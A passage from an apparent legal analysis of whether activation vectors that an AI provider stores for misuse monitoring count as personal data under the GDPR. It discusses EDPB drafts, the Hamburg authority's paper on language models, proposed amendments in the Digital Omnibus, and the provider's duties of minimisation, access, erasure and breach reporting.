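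Under the EDPB's draft, if the laboratory works on the provider's behalf, whether the vectors are personal data is judged from the provider's perspective for both of them. If the laboratory works independently but could hire someone to identify people, that person's abilities count as its own. This matters most when the encoder uses a public model, which a contractor could run too. The vectors are also personal data for the laboratory if it is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who may be able to identify people. A contract that forbids this helps the laboratory's case, but the EDPB gives it less weight than a legal prohibition.

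Even if the vectors are anonymous for the laboratory, the provider must tell its users that the laboratory receives them, just as the SRB should have named Deloitte as a recipient. Making a vector hard to invert may therefore change the recipient's legal position but not the provider's.

### Whether the Hamburg argument covers activations

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a paper by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that a language model doesn't itself contain personal data. Software splits a name such as Mia Müller into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training adjusts the model's weights according to how such fragments occur together across all the training texts. According to the paper, the fragments and weights don't point to a particular person in the way that an IP address or a vehicle's identification number can.

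The HmbBfDI accepts that attackers sometimes extract personal information from trained models. But it argues that such attacks require expertise, and that checking whether the model has reproduced or invented a text requires the original training data. Identifying someone this way could therefore take disproportionate effort, and the attacks may be illegal.

The Hamburg paper is compatible with Nikolaou and colleagues' results on hidden states, although they cite it as a view that those results call into question. The paper is about a model's weights, which combine the effects of an enormous number of texts, whereas a hidden state comes from one prompt. The HmbBfDI limits its argument to the stored model and accepts that people can demand access to personal data in a system's inputs and outputs, or demand that the data be erased.

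One of the HmbBfDI's arguments even counts against storing activations. In a footnote, it rejects comparing a model's stored representations to encrypted text, because encryption gives each text exactly one encrypted version and the key restores the text completely, whereas no key restores a model's training data. Token-level activations are much closer to encryption, because anyone with the model can recover the text from them and check the result without seeing the original. A pooled vector of a long session is harder to turn back into text, but it still comes from a single session, and the account number ties it to a customer.

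Other authorities disagree with Hamburg even about weights. In December 2024, the EDPB found in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data may contain it, according to the German federal commissioner's *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*. A session vector is a list of numbers that encode data, and the authority in Baden-Württemberg has said that such numbers may identify a person, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

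### Rules still under negotiation

The EDPB has not finished its guidance on anonymisation or pseudonymisation. It accepted comments on the anonymisation draft until 30 October 2026. Its pseudonymisation draft, Guidelines 01/2025, predates the SRB ruling, and the EDPB has since asked 115 participants from industry, universities, public bodies and other groups how the ruling affects anonymisation and pseudonymisation, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*.

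The definition of personal data could also change. In its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, the European Commission proposed adding to Article 4(1) of the GDPR. Under the proposed text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in an amended version of the regulation, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The National Law Review reports that the EDPB and the EDPS expressed marked unease about this in February 2026.

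On 21 October, the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to keep the existing definition and add an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data is personal. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in its summary *Digital Rulebook* (2026), interprets this as following the SRB ruling. The privacy group noyb believes it narrows the law and would regularly put user IDs and IP addresses outside the GDPR, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done when the Council reached agreement.

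A provider that can match vectors to named customers would probably still hold personal data under either the Commission's wording or the Council's. Which wording is adopted matters more for a recipient such as the laboratory.

### Duties that remain after minimisation

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for its purpose. A session vector may meet this requirement where a text log doesn't, because keeping the text is hard to justify if a monitor can detect misuse from vectors alone.

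The same reasoning limits what the vector can contain. If twenty scores would catch the same misuse, the provider has no good reason to keep 2,000 features. It might justify the extra features by specifying a purpose, such as detecting newly discovered methods of cyberattack, but not by saying that an interesting question could come up later. If the vector turned out to be useless for detection, it would not be adequate either.

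This requirement applies only to personal data, so meeting it doesn't exempt the vector from the GDPR. The provider also needs a legal basis for making the vector, even if it deletes the text seconds later. The EDPB says that anonymising data at once and deleting the original can count in a company's favour if it relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis. A provider that deletes the text but keeps a vector that can be linked to a person hasn't anonymised the data.

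Purpose limitation restricts how the provider may later use stored vectors. If it collected them to detect cyberattacks, it can't freely run a new probe on them to detect union organising. The GDPR sets stricter conditions for information about union membership or health, and some features may reveal such information.

Users can also ask for a copy of their data. Most people couldn't interpret a list of 2,000 feature numbers, so the provider would have to explain what the features appear to represent. Some of these descriptions will be wrong. A user might discover that the record suggests an illness they don't have, and neither the user nor the provider could check it against the deleted text.

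To erase a user's vectors, the provider has to find them or destroy the key that encrypts them. If it has removed the account numbers, it may no longer know which vectors belong to whom. Article 11 then largely excuses it from fulfilling requests for access and erasure, unless the user supplies information that lets the provider identify them, such as a saved copy of a session that it can match to a stored vector.

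The provider must protect the vectors against theft, and it normally has 72 hours to report a breach to the authorities unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. According to Lewis Silkin, the Council wants to extend the deadline to 96 hours and require a report only when a high risk to people is likely. A provider whose vectors were stolen would have to judge quickly how much they reveal, so it would need to have tested them beforehand against inversion and guess confirmation.

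The draft also includes a rule against companies describing data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. A provider could truthfully tell customers that its vectors are hard to turn back into text and still break this rule by calling them anonymous.
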